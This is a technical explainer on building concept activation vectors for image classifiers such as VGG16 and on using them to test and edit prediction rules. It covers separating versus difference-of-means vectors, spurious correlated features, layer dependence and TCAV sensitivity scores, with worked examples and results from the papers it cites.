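# Editing an image classifier's prediction rules with concept vectors

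## Background: layers, concept vectors and what counts as an edit

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "car", "zebra" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules through a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores fit the labels on a large collection of images. Some of these rules are sound, but others rely on coincidences in the collection, such as cows mostly appearing on grass. A concept vector is a direction in the space of the network's intermediate values that represents something a person can name, like grass, stripes or snow. Researchers use concept vectors to find out whether a classifier depends on the named thing, and sometimes to change the classifier if it does.

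Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017; formally published and cited as 2018) introduced concept vectors in the form that most later work follows, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their method could inspect networks but not change them. A doctor who looked at their results for a model that grades diabetic eye disease said she would like to tell the model to give less importance to one sign, which the method did not allow. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed a rule inside a network that generates pictures by altering the weights of a single layer. After one change, the network drew church towers with treetops growing out of them. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied that method to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. Concept vectors are still widely used, and in May 2026 Schnoor,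 Said and colleagues were refining the statistics of the original test in *α-TCAV*.

### From pixels to class scores

VGG16 is a convenient example because its design is simple and it is one of the networks that Santurkar and colleagues edited. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* as one of a family of networks that differ mainly in depth. VGG16 has 16 layers of weights. Its input is a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

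The first thirteen layers are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters, covering 3 by 3 positions, across the image. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. Each filter produces one grid of responses, called a channel. The first layer has 64 channels and the last convolutional layer has 512. At five points, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the grid's height and width, so 224 by 224 positions shrink to 7 by 7. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The first two produce 4,096 numbers each. The third produces 1,000 scores, one for each class in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1.3 million training images. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

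A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input, treated as a single vector. VGG16 has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 activations after its last pooling step. A convolutional layer's activations can also be split by grid position, which in this case gives 49 vectors of 512 numbers each. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one vector, while the weight-rewriting methods work position by position.

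Channels at different depths respond to different patterns. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found the images that most strongly activated a given channel in an eight-layer classifier, then traced each response back to the pixels that caused it. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in many poses. The top images for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the tracing showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects.

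A network can be split at a chosen layer into two parts: f, which contains everything up to the split, and h, which contains everything after it. For an image x, f produces the activations a = f(x), and h turns them into class scores, h(a). Together they form the original classifier, h(f(x)). Since h receives information about the image only through a, scores that depend on grass require some trace of the grass in a. Changing those activations can therefore alter the prediction without changing the image.

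### Prediction rules, and why new data changes them only indirectly

Santurkar and colleagues use "prediction rule" to mean a dependence of the classifier's output on a particular concept in the input. Their example is a classifier that uses the presence of "road" or "wheel" to predict "car". The cow-on-grass example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two photographs of cows by the sea.

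Beery and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier does at new locations. They trained it on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras and tested it on 15 kinds of animal. It got 19.06% of new pictures from the same cameras wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from cameras it had not been trained on. When they cropped every picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error rate still more than doubled at a new location. Cropping removes most of the background, so the classifier had probably tied its labels to other things as well. Lighting and camera angle also change from place to place.

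Some rules of this kind are reasonable, such as treating a wheel as evidence of a car. A road, however, is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Delzer and Bender (2026) collect some well-known cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, one that treated snow as a sign of wolves, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Ordinary testing tends to miss such rules because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlations.

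The usual remedy is to gather pictures that break the coincidence, such as cows on beaches, and train the model further on them. Santurkar and colleagues object that such pictures are hard to get and that data specifies the wanted behaviour only indirectly. New images fix what the output should be on those images, but the training procedure determines which weights change and what else changes as a result. Someone who fine-tunes a classifier (continues its training) on cars with wooden wheels cannot tell in advance whether it will then recognise a scooter or a truck with wooden wheels. Even models trained on carefully curated data learn rules that nobody intended.

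This is a reason to want a more direct tool, though changing the training data may still work. When Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods with scarce and heavily biased data, the most consistent one added altered copies of images to the training set.

### How to build a concept vector

Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. The concept doesn't have to be one of the classifier's classes, and the examples don't have to come from its training data. For the concept "striped", the construction works as follows.

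1. Collect a positive set of images that show the concept, say photographs of striped objects, and a negative set that does not. Random photographs will do for the negative set.
2. Choose a layer, pass every image through the network up to that layer, and record the activations f(x). The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Fit a linear classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart. This means finding a vector v and a number b such that v · a + b is above zero for the striped examples and below zero for the others, as far as possible. The common choices are a support vector machine or logistic regression.
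4. Keep v. The points where v · a + b equals zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and v is its normal: it stands at right angles to the boundary and points to the striped side.

With two activations instead of thousands, one could draw this on paper as two clouds of dots, a line between them and an arrow perpendicular to the line. A concept vector made this way is called a separating vector. Most papers call it a "concept activation vector", or CAV, but they also use that term for concept vectors made in other ways. A simpler method needs no linear classifier. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative set from that of the positive set, and the result is called the difference-of-means vector.

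The procedure doesn't always need much data. For one set of tests on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. However, the procedure returns a vector even for two random sets of photographs, because they also have a boundary between them, and the boundary has a normal. A first check is therefore whether the linear classifier can sort images it was not fitted on. If it can, the layer's activations carry information about stripes, but Schnoor and colleagues treat whether the image classifier uses that information to reach its prediction as a separate question. It is also uncertain how closely the normal matches the concept, and *Probing the Probes* (2025), which builds its vectors in the same way, does not treat them as the true concept directions.

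The negative examples need to be chosen as carefully as the positive ones. Kim and colleagues point out that when the negative examples are random, related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often give vectors that are far from perpendicular. This happens because both vectors partly separate pictures with hair from pictures without. An edit that removes the brown-hair direction therefore also removes part of the black-hair direction, which is an unwanted side effect.

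Relative concept vectors deal with this by separating two named concepts from each other. For example, the positive set shows brown hair and the negative set shows black hair, while the rest of the construction is unchanged. Because both sets show hair, the linear classifier has to rely on colour, or on whatever else differs between them. The position of a new image along the resulting vector indicates which of the two concepts it is closer to. With more than two concepts, the negative set can combine all but the one of interest. Kim and colleagues got a relative vector for stripes by setting striped textures against a joint set of dotted and meshed ones.

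### Where an edit can act

A network cut at a layer can be edited in several places, the first of which is a layer's weights. A convolutional layer in VGG16 with 512 input and 512 output channels has about 2.4 million weights. Bau and colleagues, and later Santurkar and colleagues, change these weights so that the layer processes one concept as it would another, for instance snow as road. The edit leaves the network's size and structure unchanged and applies to every image the network processes afterwards.

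Other methods leave the weights alone and insert an extra operation g at the cut, so the classifier computes h(g(f(x))). The operation alters the activations, typically by suppressing their component along a concept vector. Delzer and Bender tested a method of this type, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), and chose it partly because it needs little computation. If g is a projection and the next layer begins with a linear step, a weight edit can give identical results, because one can multiply the two and store the product as new weights.

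The final linear layer is a special case because each class score is a weighted sum of the incoming activations, so each weight sets how much one activation counts towards one class. In VGG16 this layer holds about 4.1 million of the network's 138 million weights. Deep Feature Reweighting, another method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, refits only this layer, using a small set of images balanced so that the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. Editing the weights by hand becomes practical when people know what each incoming activation represents. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes concept bottleneck models, in which each number entering the last part of the network stands for one labelled concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing. If that last part is linear, a person can look up how much a concept counts towards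 a class and change that weight.

Some methods involve more than one of these places. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes edits that can be applied to the activations or translated back into the weights. Right Reason ClArC, a relative of the projection method, uses a concept vector only in a penalty during further training that discourages the classifier from being sensitive to that direction.

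### What a successful edit must do

An edit usually starts from very few examples. Santurkar and colleagues use exemplars, each a pair made of an original image and an altered copy, and draw all the exemplars for an edit from one class, the target class. If the exemplars show cars whose wheels have been turned to wood, the edit should make the classifier treat wooden wheels as wheels on every vehicle, including scooters and trucks. A method that merely pushed images with wooden wheels towards the label "car" would do well on cars but worsen predictions for trucks. Santurkar and colleagues report results for the target class separately from those for all other classes, because only the latter show whether a rule has changed.

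Second, an edit must leave other predictions unchanged. Bau and colleagues combine both requirements in one objective, to change a rule "with minimal collateral damage". For a classifier, collateral damage means correct predictions that the edit turns into errors.

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) states the criteria formally, for edits that correct a single image. Reliability requires that the edited classifier give the right label for the image used in the edit. Generalization requires the right label for neighbouring images too, and locality requires that the output for every image outside the neighbourhood stay exactly the same. Applying these definitions requires specifying the neighbourhood, which is hard for a concept edit. The neighbourhood of an edit that makes snow count as road should not necessarily include every image with snow in it. Santurkar and colleagues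 acknowledge that such an edit may be inappropriate if some classes cannot be recognised without snow. The person making the edit has to decide which images the rule should apply to, because the exemplars alone do not determine this.

Locality is also awkward to measure. Santurkar and colleagues accept only settings that lower the classifier's ordinary test accuracy by no more than 0.25%. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, an average of 50 per class, so this limit allows 125 additional errors. An edit could therefore misclassify every test image of two classes and still pass. Average accuracy doesn't show which images are affected, so it is better to look for damage among images that contain the edited concept and were classified correctly before the edit.

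## Why a vector that separates examples may not represent the concept

Editing a classifier along a concept vector assumes that the vector represents the concept. A vector that separates the two sets of examples may still miss the signal direction, which is the direction the activations move when someone adds the concept to an image and changes nothing else. It may also follow the signal direction of something that often appears with the concept. For example, a vector labelled "car" may mainly represent the road under the car. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence only that the vector separates the examples. Separate evidence is needed to show that the vector follows a signal direction, and that this direction belongs to the concept.

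### Separation and direction

A separating vector is used to predict from an image's activations whether the image shows the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022, revised 2025), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues argue that to learn how the concept affects the activations, one should solve the reverse problem and predict the activations from the concept. Their argument follows one that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made in 2014 about linear models of brain recordings. A linear classifier's weights reflect both the concept and whatever else varies in the activations, because some of the weights cancel disturbances. Pahde and colleagues count both random noise and the traces of other concepts as disturbances.

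Ridge regression makes the comparison easy to write down. Give each picture i a label tᵢ, which is +1 if the picture shows the concept and −1 if it does not, and call its activations aᵢ. Ridge regression looks for the vector v and the number b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ − v · aᵢ − b)² + λ‖v‖

Here n is the number of pictures, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalises that length (textbooks usually square it). Support vector machines and logistic regression measure the errors differently, but they also predict the label from the activations. The difference-of-means vector comes from predicting the activations from the label, which means minimising

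Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − tᵢv − b‖²

where b is now a vector as well. The solution is v = cov(a, t) / var(t), the covariance of each activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. Since the label takes only two values, this vector points from the mean of the negative set to the mean of the positive set. Each entry depends on one activation and the label, and no other activation affects it.

An example with only two activations shows how much the two answers can differ. Within each set, both activations have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so a picture with a high value on one tends to have a high value on the other. The means of the two sets differ by (2, 0). The concept could be "car", which raises the first activation by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, and brightness could be a disturbance that raises both.

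The signal direction is (1, 0), and the difference of means recovers it. A linear classifier can sort the pictures better if it also uses the second activation. By itself, that activation carries no information about cars, but it does about brightness, so subtracting some of it from the first activation removes part of the disturbance. Pahde and colleagues derive how much to subtract when the noise is correlated in this way. The weight on the second activation should be minus the covariance divided by the second activation's variance, here −0.8. The separating vector is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) at length one, and lies about 39 degrees from the signal direction.

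The linear classifier separates the pictures better by using the second activation. Along the signal direction, the means of the two sets are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 2 apart, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. If both sets follow a normal distribution, a boundary halfway between the means sorts 84% of pictures correctly along the signal direction and 95% along the separating vector. The separating vector therefore detects cars better than the signal direction does, but it describes less accurately how a car changes the activations. Moving activations along it to add a car also lowers the second activation, which cars do not affect. This gives a high first activation with a low second one, a combination that is rare in real pictures.

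The angle also depends on choices unrelated to the concept, such as the strength of the penalty and the units of the activations. With the usual squared penalty, ridge regression gives a vector proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8) in this example. Setting λ to 1 narrows the angle to 22 degrees, and a very large λ gives the direction of the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, multiplying an activation by some factor divides its best weight by the same factor, since their product has to stay the same. If the first activation were ten times larger, the signal direction would still be (1, 0), but the separating vector would be proportional to (0.1, −0.8) and the angle would grow to 83 degrees, even though the pictures would be just as easy to sort. Rescaling all activations to a common range prevents this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people commonly skip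 that step. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of correlated noise, since both activations in the original example already had the same variance within each set.

### Tests against a known signal direction

Checking the argument on trained networks requires knowing the signal direction, which normally can't be determined from photographs. Pahde and colleagues therefore created the concepts themselves. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions. In 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sorted into five age bands, they brightened 20% of the pictures in one band. For the third dataset, FunnyBirds, they used computer-drawn birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all the other parts at random.

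For any picture in these datasets, they could make a copy that differed only in the concept. The signal direction for that pair is the activations of the picture with the concept minus those of the picture without it. They calculated the cosine similarity between each concept vector and these signal directions, then averaged it over the pictures. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They measured separation as the probability that a random picture with the concept lies further along the vector than a random picture without it.

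They trained one VGG16 per dataset and built both kinds of vector at each of its 13 convolutional layers, using a support vector machine for the separating vectors. The difference-of-means vector was closer to the signal direction in all 39 comparisons (13 layers for each of three datasets). The separating vectors separated the pictures better, as the theory predicts. The same pattern held for two other networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and for separating vectors from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. Rescaling the activations brought the separating vectors closer to the signal direction, but they were still farther from it than the difference-of-means vectors in the tests on each network's last convolutional layer.

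Pahde and colleagues also examined the channels with the largest entries in each vector. In the timestamp example, those channels in the difference-of-means vector responded to the timestamp. The separating vector also had large entries for channels that responded to unrelated parts of the picture. This is consistent with the explanation that some of its weights cancel disturbances, although a handful of channels is only an illustration.

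Pahde and colleagues found that the choice of vector also affected their sensitivity measurements and model corrections, with the difference of means mostly giving better results. But they expect separating vectors to work better for detecting whether a concept is present, as in concept bottleneck models built on top of an already trained network.

These datasets suit the difference of means because little else in a picture should tend to accompany the concept. The experimenters chose which pictures received a timestamp and randomised the other parts of the birds. The tests are therefore good evidence of how the two constructions handle noise, but much weaker evidence about concepts that usually appear in a particular setting, as concepts in photographs normally do.

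### Direction and meaning

*Probing the Probes* (November 2025) examines ordinary photographs. It uses a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and cut near its end. The concepts are 148 kinds of object from Broden, an image collection in which people have outlined the objects. For each concept, the researchers used logistic regression to fit a linear classifier to 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, then tested it on 100 of each.

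All 148 training sets were perfectly separable, but this has little to do with the concepts. In a space with at least 99 dimensions, a plane can divide 100 points into any two groups unless the points are specially arranged, and the layer had far more dimensions than that. Many planes can make the same division, so the resulting vector depends partly on the fitting procedure. Two standard optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, gave vectors whose entries followed clearly different distributions.

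Accuracy on new pictures is a stricter test, but the paper's main experiment shows that it is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept. The researchers first fitted a standard vector for a concept such as "horse". They then ran the linear classifier on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing horses. They fitted a second vector using those 50 pictures as the positive examples. None of the second vector's examples showed a horse, so it could only represent things that tend to appear with horses or resemble them.

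On test pictures with and without the real concept, the standard vectors reached an average accuracy of 81%, and the false-positive vectors, which were fitted without the concept, reached 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the standard vectors gained 31 percentage points over chance and the false-positive vectors gained 24. The mean cosine similarity between the two was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a room.

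The similarity figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers fitted both vectors against the same negative pictures, which makes the vectors alike even if the positive sets have nothing in common. If the means of three sets are equally far apart, the two difference-of-means vectors from the shared set meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. A stricter baseline would be the similarity between vectors for unrelated concepts fitted against the same negative set. Some of the false positives also resembled the concept itself. Those for "dog" seem to have shared features of living animals, which belong to the dog rather than its surroundings. Even so, an accuracy of 81% on new pictures does not show that a vector represents horses if a vector built without horses gets 74%.

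Changing the backgrounds gave more direct evidence. The researchers cut the objects out of the test pictures and placed them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. In these trials, the standard vectors' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the cut-and-paste pictures look unlike any of the training examples. But maps of which image regions counted towards a concept also suggested that the vectors relied on the surroundings. For "car", the standard vector responded to wheels and stretches of road. For "building", it often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there is a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors.

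The difference of means does not solve this problem, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the concept shifts the activations by s and some accompanying feature, such as road, shifts them by u. If road appears in a share p of the positive pictures and a share q of the negative ones, and the shifts simply add up, the two means differ by

s + (p − q)u

Roads have no effect on the mean difference only if they are equally common in both sets. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a road raises the second activation by 2 and appears in 90% of the pictures with cars and 10% of those without. The mean difference is then (2, 1.6), again 39 degrees from the signal direction but on the other side.

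The separating vector does better in this case. If road varies independently of everything else within each set, the second activation's variance rises to 1.36, and the least-squares separating vector points exactly along (1, 0). The weight it would give to road and the negative weight that cancels brightness add up to zero only because of the numbers in this example. The ranking that Pahde and colleagues found therefore does not always hold. Which construction comes closer to the signal direction depends on how much of the problem is correlated noise and how much is a feature that accompanies the concept.

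More pictures of the same kind do not improve the difference of means, because they only give a more exact estimate of the same mixture of concept and spurious features. *Probing the Probes* gives the example of a spurious feature that appears in 99 of 100 positive pictures. The one exception hardly changes the mean, but a linear classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. In the experiments, separating vectors became more accurate as the training sets grew from 10 to 250 pictures, while difference-of-means vectors did not. The two methods gave almost the same vectors with 10 training pictures but clearly different ones with 50. On random backgrounds, the difference of means scored 54%, slightly below the standard vectors.

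Whether it is a fault for the vector to include an accompanying feature depends on what the edit is for. The same paper suggests that a vector that captures everything correlated with the concept could be useful for removing a bias. For example, a vector that mixes the ruler with the lighting may be acceptable for stopping a classifier from relying on the whole setting of a hospital photograph. But if the edit is meant to make a classifier treat wooden wheels as wheels, the vector must not also represent the barn behind the cart.

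### Layers, related concepts and position in the image

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined three further ways a vector can differ from its label. They studied ImageNet networks and also used their own dataset, Elements, in which each picture contains several simple shapes and the experimenter controls their colour, texture and position.

Part of the problem is that a concept has no single vector across the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors at two layers consistent if adding one at the earlier layer has the same effect, for every picture, as adding the other at the later layer. They prove that this requires the function between the layers to be a linear map plus a part that repeats with the concept vector as its period. Trained networks are unlikely to contain such a function. Even the step that replaces negative numbers with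 zero can make the same addition affect different pictures differently. Raising a value from −3 to −1 changes nothing after that step, while raising it from 1 to 3 adds 2.

Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch between vectors for "striped" at late layers of a ResNet50. The mismatch stayed above zero even when they adjusted the later vector to minimise it. Random vectors had a larger mismatch, so the stripe vectors do have something in common, but the researchers suggest that each represents different components of the concept. In Elements, linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet the vector for "cross" appeared to raise the score of one class at one layer and lower it at the next. A vector's meaning therefore depends on its layer, and an edit that works at one layer may do something else at another.

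Related concepts can also share a vector, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained three classifiers on different versions of Elements. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, a small similarity appeared. When, in addition, every triangle was red, the two vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. No data in that last version could be used to distinguish the two concepts, so labelling the vector "red" rather than "triangle" is arbitrary.

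Even the partial association gave a misleading result. For a class defined only by stripes and triangular shape, the entangled vector made the classifier appear to rely on red. The classifier probably did not use the colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles.

Concepts that exclude each other showed the opposite effect. Each shape in Elements has exactly one colour, and the vectors for different colours often had negative cosine similarities. The vector for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green". Subtracting it from the activations to make a picture less red would also push them towards the other colours.

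A concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures, because the usual construction flattens the grid of activations and gives every channel a separate weight at every position. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by computing the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each grid position. When the example pictures had stripes or a colour only on one side, the lengths were large on that side and close to zero elsewhere. Such a vector represents "stripes on the left", and an edit based on it would have little effect on stripes on the right. When the examples showed the concept anywhere in the frame, the lengths evened out on average, although individual vectors could still favour some positions.

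A concept vector can depend on location in the picture without anyone intending it. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained to recognise melanoma, the vectors for medical signs were concentrated in the centre of the picture, where the lesion appears, but the vector for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top edge. Adding flipped copies of the example pictures raised that vector's accuracy but changed its concentration only slightly, so the network itself may represent dark borders differently at different edges.

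### Other ways to build the vector

Given the calculation with p and q, the obvious remedy is to choose negative pictures that match the positive ones in everything except the concept. For "car" these would be roads, car parks and driveways without cars. If road is equally common in both sets, it cancels out in the mean difference, and a linear classifier gains nothing by treating it as a sign of a car. The closest possible match is a picture paired with an altered copy of itself. Pahde and colleagues used such pairs to obtain the signal direction in their tests, and the exemplars of Santurkar and colleagues have the same form. The copy must still differ only in the concept, though, and painting snow onto a road may also make the picture brighter.

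The melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues shows that matching the negatives can go wrong. They built vectors for clinical signs such as regular and irregular vascular structures, using 70 pictures per concept. With random skin photographs as negatives, the linear classifiers reached only 50 to 65% accuracy. With negatives in which a doctor had marked the sign as absent, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%, but the vectors for signs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set was the cause, and they concluded that neither set of vectors could be used for a meaningful measurement.

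This is probably because both vectors contrasted some vascular structure with none, so both mostly represented the presence of vascular structures. Kim and colleagues described the same difficulty with brown and black hair. One of their relative vectors would probably work better here, with regular structures as the positive set and irregular ones as the negative set. That vector could distinguish the two but could not detect whether either was present. Choosing the negatives therefore means deciding which difference the vector should represent.

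*Probing the Probes* tries to solve this problem by using the outlines of objects in training. A standard linear classifier is trained only to predict whether a picture contains a car, so a road in the corner can count as evidence of a car. The paper's method instead computes a weighted sum of the activations at each grid position, and trains the weights so that this sum predicts whether the car covers that position. Predicting a car where there is only road then counts as an error. The method still produces a single concept vector.

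A simpler change is to sum each channel over the grid before fitting, which gives each channel one weight for all positions. A 7-by-7 grid then needs 49 times fewer weights, and the vector can no longer represent "car on the left". The table shows results from *Probing the Probes* for vectors fitted to 50 positive and 50 negative pictures. Each cell shows the result with separate weights at every position, then an arrow, then the result with one weight per channel. The last column gives the share of the positive evidence that fell inside the object's outline.

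| Construction | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating vector | 82.9% → 84.8% | 55.1% → 57.1% | 16.1% → 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% → 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.9% | 14.3% → 15.5% |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% → 72.8% | 59.0% → 60.7% | 23.1% → 22.5% |
| Average of separating and outline vectors | 83.1% → 84.8% | 57.1% → 58.6% | 19.3% → 20.5% |

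The vectors fitted to outlines lose the least accuracy when the background changes, but their accuracy is much lower to begin with. Sharing the weights across positions improves nearly every result and requires nothing extra, so it is the easiest recommendation to follow. But all the accuracies on random backgrounds remain close to chance, and most of the evidence still lies outside the object. Some objects in the collection cover only 1% of the picture, so a low share of evidence inside the outline is partly due to the object's size.

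However, someone has to draw the outlines, and concepts without a location, such as brightness, can't be outlined. Fitting to outlines also changed which features the vectors represented. For "car", the standard vector responded to wheels and road, while the outline-fitted one responded to shiny metal. Shiny metal is part of a car, but a person who wants to change how a classifier treats cars may not mean that either.

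In the same paper, the researchers tried to repair a finished concept vector by fitting a false-positive vector for the concept and subtracting the component the two vectors shared. In synthetic images optimised to match the "car" vector, vegetation and road were far less prominent after the subtraction. The researchers treat this as a direction for further work and note that it assumes subtraction works better than adding the false positives to the negative set and refitting the vector. Subtraction may also remove too much, since a false positive can resemble the concept for good reasons.

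*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses only the examples closest to the boundary between two concepts. The method finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that are near neighbours across the boundary. It takes the difference within each pair, scales each difference to length one, and fits a vector as similar to these differences as possible. The result is close to the average direction from one concept to the other near the boundary.

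Walker tested this mainly on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with the ten digits as the concepts. For almost every pair of digits, a small step along the boundary vector raised the intended digit's score more, and lowered the original digit's score more, than a step along the separating vector did. A smaller step was also enough to make the network classify an image of a 0 as a 2. With boundary vectors, the sum of the vector from one digit to a second and the vector from the second to a third more often gave the vector from the first to the third.

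These tests measure influence on the class scores, and the concepts were the classes themselves. A vector that points across the border between 0 and 2 should be good at turning a 0 into a 2, but this doesn't show that the method would find the signal direction of a concept such as snow, which is not a class. The method might still help with features that accompany a concept. The nearest neighbour of a picture of a car on a road could well be a picture of an empty road, so the search would find matched negatives by itself. Walker does not test this. The search compares every activation in one set with every activation in the other, so the computation grows quickly with the size of the sets. In a larger network trained on ten kinds of object, it found fewer pairs in later layers. A vector based on few pairs may fit their peculiarities, although Walker's further checks suggested that it still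 represented the relation between the concepts.

FastCAV (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) aims to make concept vectors faster to compute. *Probing the Probes* lists it among the methods that subtract one mean activation from another. Such methods avoid fitting a linear classifier for every concept and layer, and by the argument of Haufe and colleagues they should handle correlated noise better. They also have the weakness that follows from the formula with p and q, so computing a vector faster does not establish that it represents the concept.

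Another possible problem is that a network may represent many concepts in overlapping directions, making any one of them hard to find in the raw activations. Sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks, are meant to address this. The encoder converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each number represents something more specific than a single activation does. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, fitted linear classifiers to such lists. Because their decoder is linear, they could multiply each resulting vector by the decoder's weights to get an ordinary concept vector in the original activations.

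Labroo and colleagues studied two networks that grade spoken English tests, so their results may not carry over to image classifiers. One network uses a transcript, and the other uses both the recording and the transcript. The concepts were attributes of the speakers, such as first language, age and gender. Linear classifiers recovered these concepts more easily from the autoencoder's sparse lists than from the raw activations. But when the vectors were mapped back through the decoder, their measured influence on the grade became weaker, especially in layers with few activations. Better separation in the sparse lists therefore did not produce a vector with more influence on the output. The mapped vector can contain only what the decoder can reconstruct, so it will be unreliable if the autoencoder represents the concept badly.

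Using sparse features does not remove the other properties that accompany a concept in the examples either. In the main training set, speakers whose first language was Dutch had an average proficiency score of 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.64 for everyone else. A vector that separates Dutch speakers from the others can therefore partly represent proficiency, whichever set of numbers the linear classifier uses. Nobody can make a matched pair by changing only a speaker's first language, so there is no known signal direction to compare the vector with.

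## Finding whether and where the classifier uses the concept

Before editing a prediction rule, one needs evidence that the classifier follows it. This requires changing the activations or the image and measuring how the class scores change. Being able to read the concept from a layer's activations is not enough, because the scores may not depend on the concept.

The last layer of VGG16 shows how a network could encode a concept without using it. The layer turns 4,096 activations into 1,000 class scores, each a weighted sum. These sums can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions in the activations, so at least 3,096 dimensions have no effect on any score. If a concept shifted the activations only within those dimensions, a linear classifier trained on the activations could detect the concept perfectly, but the concept would never affect a prediction.

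### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues test for dependence by taking a very small step along the concept vector. Let v be a concept vector of length one, and let hₖ(a) be the score that the rest of the network gives class k, before the softmax. The concept sensitivity of that score for an image x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

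The gradient ∇hₖ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. S(x), the dot product of this gradient and the concept vector v, is the sum of these rates weighted by the entries of v. If S(x) is positive for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", moving the image's activations slightly towards "striped" raises its zebra score. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of a class's images for which S(x) is positive.

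Suppose a layer has two activations, the zebra score is 3a₁ − a₁a₂, and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). The gradient is then (3 − a₂, −a₁), and four zebra images might give these results:

| Activations | Gradient | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| (2, 0) | (3, −2) | 1.2 |
| (1, 2) | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| (2, 4) | (−1, −2) | −2.0 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The average sensitivity is only 0.1, because the one negative value is large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score uses only the sign of each value and that a different measure could also include its size.

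Ignoring the size of the sensitivity can make TCAV scores misleading near the end of a network. If everything after the cut is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score must be 0 or 1 (unless the sensitivity is exactly zero), even if the concept hardly matters. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use this to explain why scores of this kind become more extreme towards the output. It may also partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that a concept for race had a stronger influence on "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the final prediction.

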